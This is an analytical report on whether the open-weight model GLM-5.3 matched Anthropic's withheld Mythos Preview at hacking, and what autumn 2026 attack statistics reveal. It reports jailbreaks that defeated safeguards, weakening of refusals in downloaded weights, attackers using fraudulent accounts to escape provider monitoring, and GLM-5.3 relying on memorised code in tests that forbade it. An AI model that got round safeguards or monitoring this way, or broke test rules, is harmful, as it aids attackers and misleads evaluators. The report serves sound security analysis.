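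A broader benchmark, ExploitGym, shows a clearer difference. It covers hundreds of flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 (17.5%), with two hours for each. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.3 was 105 of 869 (12.1%). If each task is treated as one independent attempt, the 5.4-point gap has a 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points. The two companies used slightly different sets of tasks and measured the two hours differently, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Mythos Preview's total excludes 69 successes in which it used a different flaw from the intended one. Unless Z.ai made the same exclusion, GLM-5.3 was more than 5.4 points behind.

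Building one exploit is only part of an attack. The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required planning and carrying out several dependent stages in a simulated network. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23% of runs, and probably fewer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs on the same benchmark, according to data collected by Epoch AI. If the scenarios were equally hard in both tests, GLM-5.3 was weaker at multi-stage attacks.

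The news coverage mostly compared GLM-5.3 with models other than Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compared the three scenarios GLM-5.3 completed with nine of ten for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the tests were not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* added a closed model that had completed twelve of twelve. Hacktron's *php2shell*, a post by a security company, describes a single task, adapting a known exploit to a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in about six, while GLM-5.3 had failed after more than twenty. These results show that GLM-5.3 is behind the newest closed models, but they don't show whether it can match Mythos Preview, the subject of the April warning.

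GLM-5.3 was thus close to Mythos Preview at exploiting V8, but probably somewhat weaker across a wider range of software and in long attacks. Serious harm is therefore stronger evidence for the warnings than an autumn without it is against them, because Mythos Preview might have done damage that GLM-5.3 did not. The extra months that defenders had to prepare have the same effect.

### How many months behind

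Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones seem inconsistent because they measure different things. The usual method is to find the earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open one and count the months between their releases. Using this method, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, puts the same model four to seven months behind. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks, on which it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. So the two governments' testers agree on short tasks, and the extra three months come from sustained attacks. AISI treats the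 seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

Epoch AI also reports an average gap of four months since January 2026, but its figure is for an index of general ability. The match with CAISI's figure is partly a coincidence, because GLM-5.2 compared quite differently with Mythos Preview in mathematics than in exploit building. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also identified a bias that can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower the models' scores.

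The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times. That lag does not rule it out as a comparable release, because four months before August was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Closed models had improved since then. On ExploitBench, Z.ai scored its own model at 54.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5. An open model can therefore trail the best models of its day and still match one that a developer withheld a few months earlier.

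Still, a gap in months can't replace a direct comparison of the models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both date from April, but CAISI's scores for exploit building put them more than 16 points apart, so "the frontier of April" could mean either. AISI cautioned that its estimate for GLM-5.2 could not be used to predict whether later open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models were four months behind it, an open equivalent would have been due about eleven months after April, in March 2027. That fits Anthropic's forecast in May, in which Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 came out within three.

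### What can spoil a match

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and a plan so it can act as an agent. When Cheng and colleagues reported their results, only one model besides Mythos Preview had fully exploited any ExploitBench flaw. It fully exploited 2 of 41, and only with its developer's own harness. Iozzo found in *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that a good harness closed most of the bug-finding gap between open-weight models and Anthropic's Opus. A fair comparison gives each model the best harness that an attacker could reasonably obtain. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

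Results also depend on limits on time and on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Z.ai reports that on ExploitGym, Kimi K3 exploited 36 flaws with a limit of two hours per flaw and 70 with six hours, while GLM-5.3 exploited 105 and 130. Kimi K3 had about a third as many successes as GLM-5.3 under the shorter limit and more than half as many under the longer one. Criminals can let a model run overnight, so a tester should extend the limit until more time stops making much difference.

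Models that can do the same work may differ in cost. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6. Kumari reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two known flaws for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, using eight hours of computing and twenty minutes of human attention. Those prices are for running the models on someone else's computers. An attacker who wants to run the full GLM-5.3 privately needs a server with several expensive chips, because its 753 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes even when compressed to one byte each. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview in ability but still be too expensive for some of the people the warning was about.

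A high score may also reflect memory instead of skill. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model remembered from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, while in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the 80% is not the share of successes due to memory alone. The figure also does not cover the 13 attack scenarios. GLM-5.3 kept using remembered code even in tests that forbade it. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the model's parameters.

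ExploitBench could have the same problem. The flaws it uses are public and already repaired, so a model trained later has had more chance to learn descriptions of them, or even exploits written for them. That would favour GLM-5.3 over Mythos Preview, though Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory as well. The cleanest remedy is to test models on flaws that were unpublished when they were trained. Anthropic did this on a small scale when its researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to search for new flaws. Kumari writes that in one session the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working exploit. The model could not have remembered those flaws from training, but one session is weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

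How much memorisation matters also depends on the claim being tested. A criminal attacking a hospital that hasn't updated its software for two years can use an exploit whether the model remembers it or invents it. Remembered exploits are of little use against flaws that are still secret or became public within the past week.

Anthropic and Z.ai, which both tested GLM-5.3, had reasons to prefer a high score, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would be. Z.ai gains customers when its model scores well. Anthropic had predicted that such a model would appear, so a close match made its April decision look farsighted. Tom's Hardware also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for regulation while it reported on a competitor's dangers. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low score, because a free model that equals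 its restricted one hurts its business.

Government institutes can check developers' figures and have no model to sell, although an American agency judging a Chinese company is not wholly impartial. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's performance on exploitation benchmarks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar result on 30 October, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

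Honest testers can still produce scores that are not comparable. Z.ai's score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is close to CAISI's 57.2 for Mythos Preview. But Z.ai ran each task three times and gave credit for every step the model completed in any run, which can raise the score above the average of single runs but cannot lower it. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 rose from 21.4% to 24% between two reports in the same month, a larger change than its stated margin of error. A three-point difference between two laboratories could come entirely from how they ran the test.

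## Comparing safeguards and users

Even if GLM-5.3 had exactly matched Mythos Preview in capability, its release could have done much more or much less harm than a release of Mythos Preview would have. Harm depends on what a model can do, how many attackers can get it, what it costs them, and whether its developer can stop or identify them.

Anthropic keeps its models' weights private and offers only controlled access, as Kumari notes, so the realistic alternative to withholding Mythos Preview in April was a hosted release with filters. Anthropic's written warning, however, was about such capabilities spreading "without the necessary safeguards". GLM-5.3 is therefore better evidence about that warning than about the decision to withhold the model.

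### How each difference biases the check

Each row of the table supposes two equally capable models that differ in one respect only.

| The released model has... | Harm, compared with releasing the withheld model | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards | More | Overstates what a guarded release of the withheld model would have done |
| Stronger safeguards | Less | A quiet period is weak evidence about an unguarded release |
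| A lower price per task | More | Overstates the harm, because poorer attackers can join in |
| Heavier hardware requirements | Less | Understates the harm, because many people can download the model but not run it |
| Better command of the victims' languages | More | Overstates the harm, mainly from scams |
| More users | More, if they include more attackers | Overstates the harm |
| More defenders for each attacker | Less | Understates the harm from a release that reaches fewer defenders |
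| No provider watching how people use it | Probably more, but outsiders can trace less of it | Overstates the true harm and may understate the recorded harm |

A released model can help test a warning about a withheld one even if their safeguards differ. If the released model has weaker safeguards than the withheld one would have had, and little harm follows, releasing the withheld model with its safeguards would probably have caused even less. If harm does follow, it is harder to interpret, because better safeguards might have prevented it. When the released model has the stronger safeguards, harm is stronger evidence for the warning because it happened despite them, but little harm may only mean that the safeguards worked.

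The number of users is hard to measure for an open-weight model. The page for *GLM-5.3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month. But a company may download a model once and serve thousands of people with it, while an automated system may download it every day without adding any users. Download counts also don't measure how many users want to break into a hospital's network. Attacks might even fall if a model gained a hundred thousand users who were all programmers checking their own code.

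Language matters less for exploits, which consist of code, than for fraud, where the model has to sound convincing to the victim. Researchers can therefore largely ignore language when they check the claim about newly found flaws, but not when they count money lost to crime of every kind.

### Partners, guarded access and open weights

Developers released strong hacking models in three ways in 2026, and each tests a different version of the warning. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in November Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the company was still keeping it out of general release. The model's record since April therefore tests only the claim that even vetted users would misuse it or let it escape. An uneventful record would suggest that Anthropic chose its partners well, but it would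 be no evidence of what criminals would do with the model, because they were not supposed to have it.

Releasing such a model to the general public with safeguards tests whether attackers can still use it to do serious harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 this way in April, with what its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls its "strongest set of safeguards to date". In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) described the model as comparable to Mythos and pointed out that it was generally available. However, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI, which had run the tests, stressed that its results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get.

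GPT-5.5 also came with different rules for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme in which vetted defenders get fewer refusals when they look for flaws, analyse malware or check repairs. OpenAI still blocks them from activities such as stealing passwords or deploying malware. The programme changes the ratio of attackers to defenders among people with access to the model's full ability, so a summer without major cyberattacks after GPT-5.5's release would be weak evidence about the effects of giving everyone the same access.

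AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. This shows that skilled specialists could defeat the safeguards at the time of the test. The test didn't measure how many criminals did so, which we would need to know to check the warnings.

Claude Fable 5 came closer to the release that Anthropic had decided against in April. Anthropic released it on 9 June with filters that hand risky requests to a weaker model. Axios reported that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, and less than three months later the company judged its new ones good enough. A wave of attacks carried out through Fable 5 would have strongly supported the April decision by showing that even improved safeguards failed, but a lack of attacks would also be compatible with that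 decision, because the new safeguards may have worked.

These filters also hinder some defenders. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, said the company expected to block some harmless requests at first. Some of those would come from people trying to secure their own systems. A release with safeguards can therefore reduce the model's help to both attackers and defenders, which makes its net effect on attacks harder to predict.

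Fable 5 was at first a very short test, because Anthropic suspended it worldwide about a week after launch. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* traces the suspension to a decision in Washington to block foreign access. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the suspension, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. A count of months without incidents after 9 June therefore needs to exclude the time when nobody could use Fable 5 and allow for users who moved to an open-weight model in the meantime.

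Z.ai first released GLM-5.3 to partners. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.ai reserved the sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and added refusals of malicious requests. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable hacking models. Attackers outside the partner programme could not download GLM-5.3 until late August, so a count of harm from the open release should start then, not on the announcement date.

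The safeguards that came with the weights did little. Irregular tested the unmodified official version, and Help Net Security reports that the model refused none of the offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They also found that someone with the weights could weaken the refusals while keeping most of the model's normal ability. Anthropic was describing a competitor's model, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards were weak.

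GLM-5.3 thus comes close to the spread of a capable model without effective safeguards, which the April warning described. It is a poor stand-in for a release of Mythos Preview with safeguards, so harm that followed GLM-5.3 would not prove that Anthropic was right to refuse such a release.

Leaving material about attacks out of a model's training is one protection that survives downloading, because there is less ability for anyone to unlock. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that this was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Such a model may lack the capability described in a warning. If so, it isn't a comparable release for testing that warning, however well it scores in other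 fields.

### One capability, two releases

A small calculation shows how much safeguards and users can matter. The expected number of extra incidents from a release is roughly

N × (1 − b) × p,

where N is the number of attackers willing and able to use the model, b is the share of them whom the safeguards stop, and p is the chance that an attacker who gets through causes an incident that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose that two models are equally capable, so that p is 10% for both. The other numbers are invented too.

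| | Hosted, with safeguards | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Willing and able attackers (N) | 200 | 500 |
| Share whom safeguards stop (b) | 95% | 20% |
| Attackers who get through | 10 | 400 |
| Expected extra incidents | 1 | 40 |

The open release causes 40 times as many incidents as the hosted one, with no difference in capability. The larger number of attackers accounts for a factor of 2.5 and the weaker safeguards for a factor of 16. Someone who saw the 40 incidents and assumed that a hosted release would have caused as many would overestimate by 39. Someone who watched only the hosted release might see no incidents and conclude that the capability is harmless, even though it causes 40 incidents when people can download the model. If incidents occur independently, the chance that the hosted release causes none is e^(−1), or about 37%.

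Testers often measure the share of attempts a safeguard stops, but b is the share of attackers it stops. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries ten times then has a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance of failing every time, so the filter stops only about 60% of such attackers. Expected incidents from the hosted release rise from 1 to 8, and the open release is only five times as harmful as the hosted one. A provider can reduce the expected incidents again by closing an account after the first suspicious request, if the attacker can't easily open another.

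Someone running a model on their own machine can keep trying to bypass its safeguards, because nobody can close their account. If each try independently had a 64% chance of success, the lowest bypass rate Fasano and colleagues found, an attacker would have less than a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. The 20% in the table is therefore probably generous to GLM-5.3.

The difference between 200 and 500 attackers is more speculative. An open-weight model may require expensive hardware, which should deter some attackers. The example assumes that the model attracts even more because its developer can't see what they are doing.

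### Does being watched deter attackers?

Joshua Saxe argued for this assumption in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published in June, two months before GLM-5.3. He wrote that attackers could already open false accounts with the leading AI companies and coax their models into helping, but that the companies logged everything. If a company later discovered the misuse, defenders could learn the attackers' techniques, goals and targets. Saxe called this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and thought it had limited attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months.

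He thought GLM-5.2 removed that drawback. It was the first open-weight model widely regarded as able to carry out long tasks by itself, and an attacker could run it privately on eight high-end AI chips (H200s). He expected some criminals to host open models and sell access to others, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. His policy conclusion was nearly the reverse of Anthropic's. He wanted the best models to reach defenders quickly, even if attackers sometimes got access to the hosted versions too, because somebody would at least be monitoring those versions.

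Monitoring did not deter every attacker. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its tools to automate break-ins that September. ASPI's news digest *Operation Endgame targets global malware networks* summarises the report, in which Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said his team had not seen that degree of automation before. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies.

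Two later cases involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Straits Times reports that a group called Slime22 used it to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* describes another suspected Chinese attacker who used it through intermediary services. According to the same article, Anthropic revealed in February 2026 that three Chinese AI laboratories had sent millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories wanted to copy the model's abilities, not break into systems, but the number of accounts suggests that false ones were not hard to get.

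These cases show that monitoring does not keep every attacker away, but Saxe did not claim that it does. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it keeps many away, because an attacker who decides against using Claude leaves no trace. State-backed hackers are also the least likely to be deterred by monitoring. When a provider publishes its logs, a hacker working for a government that will not extradite them loses a technique or a target but is unlikely to go to prison, while a criminal in a country whose police cooperate with American companies risks more.

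Providers don't see everything either. The Straits Times describes a small hacking-tools company whose staff used ChatGPT to help build a program for decrypting stolen messages. At least in that account, researchers found out from thousands of the company's own screenshots, which it had left on a public drive, and not from OpenAI's logs.

The best evidence about why attackers choose a model comes from TeamT5, the Taiwanese research firm behind much of the same article. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers sought Western models but that the models' guardrails took "a lot more effort to bypass". According to TeamT5, Chinese hackers preferred the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for their performance, low cost, weak guardrails and openness to modification; it did not list fear of exposure as a reason. This supports a more modest version of Saxe's argument, in which hosted models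 make attackers' work slower and harder, and open weights remove those difficulties. It also casts some doubt on whether GLM-5.2 was the turning point, because two months after its release the hackers TeamT5 was watching still favoured DeepSeek.

Saxe's claim about what defenders lose was better supported. When attackers run a model themselves, no provider can notice them. Lee (2026) adds in *Dark models* that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use, so it tends to stay hidden even when the models are hosted. He cites a July attack on Taiwanese government systems in which up to eight AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. Dream, the security firm that investigated the attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used.

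This distorts any comparison of incidents by model. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies as evidence of misuse in real cyberattacks. These analyses can cover only the models that the companies can monitor, so a list of known incidents will over-represent Claude and ChatGPT relative to models that nobody monitors. If outsiders in the worked example can trace half of the incidents from the hosted model but only a tenth of those from the open one, they would expect to count 0.5 incidents from the hosted model and 4 from the open one. They would conclude that the open release was 8 times as harmful, when it was actually 40 times as harmful.

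### Why attackers may ignore the most capable model

In August TeamT5 said that it had not yet recorded an incident involving Kimi K3, although the model was more powerful than the DeepSeek models that hackers were using. Its researchers believed that Kimi K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. CAISI had found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so apparently, for a few weeks, attackers were not using the strongest open-weight hacking model available.

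This is only weak evidence that a model like Kimi K3 is harmless. It had been out for little more than a month, TeamT5 could not always identify the model behind an attack, and the report was mainly about hackers linked to the Chinese government. But the explanation makes economic sense. Suppose that an attempt with a cheap model costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p₁, while a stronger model costs c₂ and succeeds with probability p₂. The stronger model is worth the extra money only if a successful attack brings in more than

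(c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁).

If the cheap model costs $50 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, and the stronger one costs $500 and succeeds 8% of the time, the stronger model is worth its price only when a successful attack brings in more than $450 / 0.03, or $15,000. A thief hoping to steal a few thousand dollars would do better with the cheap model, while a ransomware gang expecting $1 million from a hospital would do better with the stronger one. A high price therefore protects small victims more than large ones, and a check that mostly counts petty crime could miss a change in the attacks that matter most for judging the warning.

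Some well-funded attackers may also have little use for the extra ability. TeamT5 said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks such as collecting internet addresses and mapping a company's domains. If both models can do that work equally well, p₂ equals p₁ and no prize is large enough to justify the more expensive model. An investigator who looks only for attacks that used the most capable model will overlook this kind of harm, although withholding that model would not have prevented it.

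GLM-5.3 was more affordable than its size might suggest. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its American rivals. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, according to its model card, so Saxe's estimate of eight H200s should also apply to it. Its Hugging Face page also listed 37 quantised versions, which store each parameter less precisely to save memory. The weights would take up about 375 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, half as much as at one byte, though quantising usually reduces a model's ability somewhat.

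Mythos Preview would probably have cost far more to run than GLM-5.3. If Lambert's guess of about a hundred chips was roughly right, many attackers who can afford to run GLM-5.3 could not have afforded to run a leaked copy of Mythos Preview. If cost were the only difference, the harm after GLM-5.3's release would therefore be an overestimate of the harm from such a leak.

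## Measuring cyberattacks after GLM-5.3 and tracing their cause

GLM-5.3 was available for anyone to download from late August 2026. Over the next three months, security companies and governments reported a sharp rise in attacks run largely by AI. This sequence fits the April warning, but the release may not have caused the rise. To find out, an investigator needs to measure the harm, estimate how much would have occurred without the release, and identify which models the attackers used.

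### Four things to count

Arguments about the autumn draw on counts of flaws disclosed, flaws exploited, breaches reported and services disrupted, often as if these were interchangeable.

Disclosed flaws are the easiest measure to count but the least informative about harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably speeding up both discovery and exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google counted 5,045 newly published flaws in January and 10,740 in August, but saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of those published during the year. Some of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping, since more organisations can now issue the official numbers that identify flaws, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.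 The count also misses some flaws, because cloud companies often repair their own servers without requesting a number. In October Microsoft repaired a record 1,407 flaws in one monthly update, and Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) lists only one of them as a zero-day that attackers had already used.

Exploited flaws are closer to what Anthropic warned about, but the total depends on who counts them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives figures from the security company VulnCheck, and Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) gives figures from Rapid7, another security company.

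| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January–August | 141 | Flaws both published and exploited in the period |
| VulnCheck | January–June | Nearly 500 | Flaws added to its own catalogue of exploited flaws, whatever their age |
| Zero Day Clock | January–August | 674 | Flaws that any of several catalogues listed for the first time |
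| Rapid7 | July–September | 43 | Newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity |

VulnCheck's total per month is almost five times Google's. Someone who compared one company's baseline with the other's autumn figure could therefore find a fivefold rise or fall that never happened.

Official records also don't always show when attacks began. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that it knows attackers have used. It added six on 26 August, within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but five of them dated from between 2015 and 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix*. The date of a listing shows when the agency had evidence of attacks, which may have begun much earlier. A flaw on the list also counts the same whether attackers used it once or against a hundred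 thousand servers.

Breach reports count victims. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to IT Pro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended almost exactly when GLM-5.3's weights came out, so it is a convenient baseline for British incidents. But victims can report only what they notice, and one compromised supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to report a breach in the same week.

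Disrupted services matter most to the public but are the hardest to use as a statistic because they are rare. Counting them also leaves out near misses, as well as theft and espionage, which work best when services keep running. For example, the count would omit the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid. Boston 25 News reports that Britain and EU member states attribute the attack to Russia's security service, and that 500,000 people could have lost electricity if it had succeeded.

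### Estimating the trend without GLM-5.3

Attacks were already increasing before August. If the count tends to grow by a steady percentage, a simple model is

log(count in month t) = a + b × t + d × (1 after the release, 0 before it).

Here b is the growth that was happening anyway, and e^d is the factor by which the count jumped at the release. The published totals for disclosed flaws show how much b matters. They grew from 5,045 to 10,740 over seven months, or about 11% a month. Two more months at that rate would give about 13,300 in October, 24% above August, without any contribution from GLM-5.3.

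The trend is uncertain. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that disclosures had already passed 10,000 in July, so growth had slowed to at most 7% a month by August. Projecting that slower rate gives no more than about 12,400 disclosures in October, and 13,300 would be at least 7% above that projection. An investigator should therefore choose the baseline months before seeing the later figures.

Exploited zero-days are the outcome that best fits Anthropic's concern. IT Pro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026) reports that Google tracked 100 of them in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or between six and nine a month. The average for January to August 2026 was 11 a month. August alone had 22, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), so the seven months before it must have averaged about nine. Woollacott (2026),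 in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, relays Google's caution that monthly counts swing with software makers' release cycles and with bursts of activity from single campaigns. The August count is therefore less unusual than it would be if zero-days came to light independently at about nine a month, in which case a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 3,000 months.

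The open release of GLM-5.3 did not cause the August jump, because outsiders had the weights for only the last few days of the month. August therefore belongs in the baseline. Google's published monthly count also ends in August. Google repeated the August figure in its November report without adding later months, so there are no later figures to compare with the baseline for the outcome that matters most.

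VulnCheck's figures, by contrast, show no growth in early exploitation in the months before the release, although disclosures soared. In the first half of 2025 VulnCheck listed 432 exploited flaws and had evidence that attackers exploited 32.1% of them, or about 139, before disclosure or within a day of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Third of Exploited Vulnerabilities Weaponized Within a Day of Disclosure*. In the first half of 2026 the share was 23.4% of nearly 500, or about 117. Neither series counts only secret flaws, because some flaws had appeared in public advisories before they received an official number, as VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

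The available later figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026) reports that CISA added 15 flaws to its list of exploited flaws during one week in late November, ten of them on a single day. Zero Day Clock's 674 listings to August average about 19 a week, but they combine several catalogues, so a count of 15 from one agency doesn't show whether exploitation rose or fell.

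Third-quarter statistics have a different defect, because July and August came before the weights were available. CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026) reports that 21% more Kaspersky users on Windows and 37% more on Linux encountered exploits in the third quarter than in the second. Ransomware groups listed 881 American victims on their sites in the second quarter, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026), and 1,112 in the third, according to Rapid7's next report, an increase of 26%. If July and August had stayed at the second quarter's average of about 294 listings a month, September would have needed about 525, nearly 80% more, for GLM-5.3 to account for the whole rise.

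War is another possible cause of a rise in cyberattacks. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) reports that Iran-backed attacks on the United States rose sharply after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Anyone comparing autumn 2026 with autumn 2025 would wrongly attribute those attacks to AI. Comparing autumn 2026 with the preceding spring and summer avoids most of that error because the war had already begun by then. The error would remain if the fighting or the hacking intensified again when GLM-5.3 was released.

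### Exploits and guessed passwords

Another way to allow for wars and busy criminal seasons is to compare two kinds of attack that they should affect equally but the new capability should not. Mythos Preview stood out for turning flaws into working exploits. Guessing a weak password takes no such skill. If exploit-building ability was driving the rise, attacks through newly found flaws should have grown faster than attacks through guessed passwords. The comparison is a ratio of ratios:

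(E after ÷ E before) ÷ (P after ÷ P before),

where E is the number of attacks using newly found flaws and P the number using guessed passwords. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E rises from 20 a month to 50 and P from 200 to 300. E has grown 2.5 times and P 1.5 times, so exploit attacks are about 67% more common than the general rise would explain.

This works only if, without the new model, both kinds of attack would have grown by the same proportion. GLM-5.3 may also increase password guessing, because a model in a harness can try passwords all night. If it multiplied both kinds of attack by 2.5, the ratio would be 1, but an investigator who concluded that the model was harmless would be badly wrong, because the ratio measures only the harm specific to strong exploit-building. The ratio also rises when attackers switch from password guessing to exploits, even if the total number of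 attacks stays the same.

Investigators also need to classify n-days carefully. An n-day is a flaw whose details are public but which many users have not yet patched, so it falls between a zero-day, which is still secret, and a guessed password. Attackers can study the patch to work out what was wrong, and AI makes this faster. According to Greig, Google attributed most of 2026's growth in exploitation to quick use of serious known flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". An investigator who groups every n-day with the zero-days will find a larger effect than one who counts them separately. Attacks on a flaw disclosed last week are a much better test of exploit-building than attacks on one from 2019, because working exploits for the older flaw are already in circulation.

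None of the counts above separates attacks that used exploits from attacks that used passwords month by month. The NCSC could probably produce such a series, because it already sorts incidents by how the attacker got in. Among large British organisations, 88% of incidents in the year to August began through flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote services. Until someone publishes a monthly series, the best substitute is investigators' reports on individual attacks.

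### The attacks of autumn 2026

The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks run by AI agents in September and 126 in October, when its figures appeared late that month. The rate rose from 1.5 a day to more than four. Both figures date from after GLM-5.3's release, so they show rapid growth but not whether it began in late August. CrowdStrike presumably counts operations rather than victims, because a single October campaign had more targets than its total for the month.

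A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China ran that campaign. In the 11 days from 17 October, it attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence firms. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while these agents could exceed 1,500. According to CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review, the agents pursued "multiple attack paths in parallel" and changed approach when one failed.

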